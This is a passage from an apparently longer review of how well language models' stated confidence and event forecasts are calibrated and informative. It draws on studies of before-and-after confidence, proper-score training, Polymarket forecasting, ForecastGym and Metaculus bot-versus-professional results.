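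The second method in the table does well on every measure, but it gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, so it can't help a user choose among them. Xia and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when they tested ten confidence methods on 11 language models. Most methods gave steady confidence to rewordings of the same answer, but their confidence also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. A user might learn from such confidence which questions are hard for a model, but not which of its answers to trust.

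### Before and after solving a problem

A model's confidence can also change as it works. Before GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each problem, Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked them how likely they were to solve it. After they answered, Kale asked how likely their answer was to be right. The problems were 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematical questions and 400 logic puzzles.

| Model and task | Expected calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
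|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

Both numbers in each row concern the same answers, so they can be compared fairly. The clearest change is Sonnet's in mathematics. Before it attempted the problems, its confidence was no better than chance at predicting which ones it would get right. Afterwards it was fairly good at this, and the improvement is much larger than the margin of error. On trivia, Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.656 to 0.703 while its calibration error hardly changed. The margin of error is about 0.05 on each figure, so the rise could be due to chance. If the rise is real, it is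 a case of equal calibration with unequal information.

GPT-5.4's logic results show the opposite pattern. After solving, its calibration error fell by 0.2 and its Brier score improved from 0.469 to 0.313, but its AUROC barely moved. In Foster and Hart's terms, its labels improved with little change in its sorting. Even the improved Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get, so a user should not rely on the model's stated confidence levels as they are, though recalibrating them might make them useful. On the same puzzles, Sonnet's confidence got worse on both measures after solving, so solving a problem first doesn't always improve a model's judgement of its answer.

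### Training that improves only the labels

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports an experiment in which researchers trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters using a proper score, which rewards resolution as well as calibration. Each answer earned 1 point if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, minus the squared error of the model's stated confidence. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise.

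This happens because training makes the better-rewarded answers and confidence levels more likely. The model can therefore learn only from confidence levels that it actually produces. Before training, the three models examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. The trained model learned to shift between a few high values until its confidence was about right on average. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%.

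To fix this, the researchers first trained the model on examples spread evenly over the whole range of confidence. The target for each answer was halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, 1 if correct and 0 if not. Adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination under all five training methods they tried. A proper score rewards a model for being informative, but the model may need preliminary training to learn how.

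### Forecasting events from memory

Forecasts of world events avoid the own-answer problem because every model predicts the same outcomes. In Li and colleagues' test of 3,000 Polymarket questions without search, described in the opening section, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 on the later questions. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.216. The models beat that by 0.024 to 0.033, which is statistically clear with over 1,000 questions each but smaller than the coarse advisor's lead of 0.04.

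Li and colleagues split Opus's score into its parts. Opus had a resolution of 0.034, out of a possible 0.215, and a squared calibration error of 0.012. Miscalibration therefore cancelled about a third of what its forecasts could have contributed to the score. Correcting the miscalibrated probabilities would still have left Opus slightly less informative than the coarse advisor.

Newer versions did no better, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, a small but statistically significant difference. The four Claude models also tended to make large errors on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.75 between their squared errors. A user who had consulted one would probably have gained little from asking another.

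These results were meant to cover only events after the models' training data ended, but the start date was too early for some models. Li and colleagues counted questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward, but they give Sonnet 4.6 a training cutoff of January 2026. At least 480 of the 1,152 questions counted for Sonnet 4.6 had resolved by then. There is little sign that this overlap helped, since Opus 4.1 had the best score and was the only Claude model whose cutoff came before all of these questions resolved.

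### The same evidence for every model

A model that can search the web may know much more, but its score then also depends on what it finds. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) remove differences in search by giving every model the same search results. From 14 September 2026, they collected search results every two days for 150 open questions on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. After the events, they showed the models the stored results, hid the market price and asked for forecasts. The table gives Brier scores for the last forecast on each of the 144 questions that had been settled.

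| Forecaster | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Market price | – | 0.176 |

Without evidence, all four models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The Claude models in Li and colleagues' test did better, but their questions were easier to guess. Tao and colleagues left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, which made general knowledge about what usually happens less useful. With evidence, every model improved, and three of the four were too close to rank. All four did significantly worse than the market.

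Tao and colleagues then decomposed the scores for the four models' average forecast. The average forecast was as well calibrated as the market, but its resolution was about half the market's.

The models' average forecasts were also spread as widely as the market's prices, despite the difference in resolution. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, resolution equals the variance of the forecasts, so two such forecasters with equal spread must have equal resolution. Both the models and the market must therefore have had some calibration error, at least in this sample. The errors could have been equal in size and opposite in direction, with the models' forecasts too extreme and the market's prices too moderate. With only 144 questions, chance could also account for part of the discrepancy.

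Tao and colleagues traced most of the gap to missing information. On ordinary sports bets, which made up more than half of the forecasts, the models came within 0.004 of the market. The gap came mainly from questions on topics such as album sales and review scores. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. It sold 61,000. In the forecasts that trailed the market most, missed public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. That estimate is rough because a language model that knew the outcomes assigned the causes.

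Better searching could matter more than a better model. Giving Gemini the results of a different search service changed its Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models' scores differed by at most 0.027. Resolution measured this way depends on both the model and the evidence it receives. The models' forecasts also seem to have contained little information that the market price lacked, since blending them with the price did worse than using the price alone.

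The study gives a strong reason to distrust tests that let models search for news about past events. Tao and colleagues repeated some of their searches after 60 questions had been settled, asking the search services for only pages published before the forecast date. One service still returned results that practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini's Brier score was 0.080 with that service's results, compared with 0.224 with results from the study's main service that had been stored at the time.

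### Forecasting systems and professional forecasters

The strongest AI forecasters run a model through a long research process with search tools and helper agents, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes. In one trial, such a system took five minutes and $8 to produce a forecast citing 212 sources.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared AI systems with its professional forecasters since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the latest round. The professionals' lead was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 in spring 2026. This is consistent with the report of likely parity between AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench.

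The summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be up to 6 points in either direction. The result rules out a lead like the professionals' in 2025, but it doesn't show that the two teams were equally good. Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

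The quality of AI forecasters varies widely. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, so a user who picked a bot at random would have no reason to expect professional-level forecasts. *ForecastGym*'s results are compatible with the best bots nearly matching professionals, because its models worked from a fixed set of search results and its benchmark was a market price instead of a team of people.

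The Metaculus comparison also gives each team a single score, which doesn't show whether the two teams would suit users with different decision thresholds.
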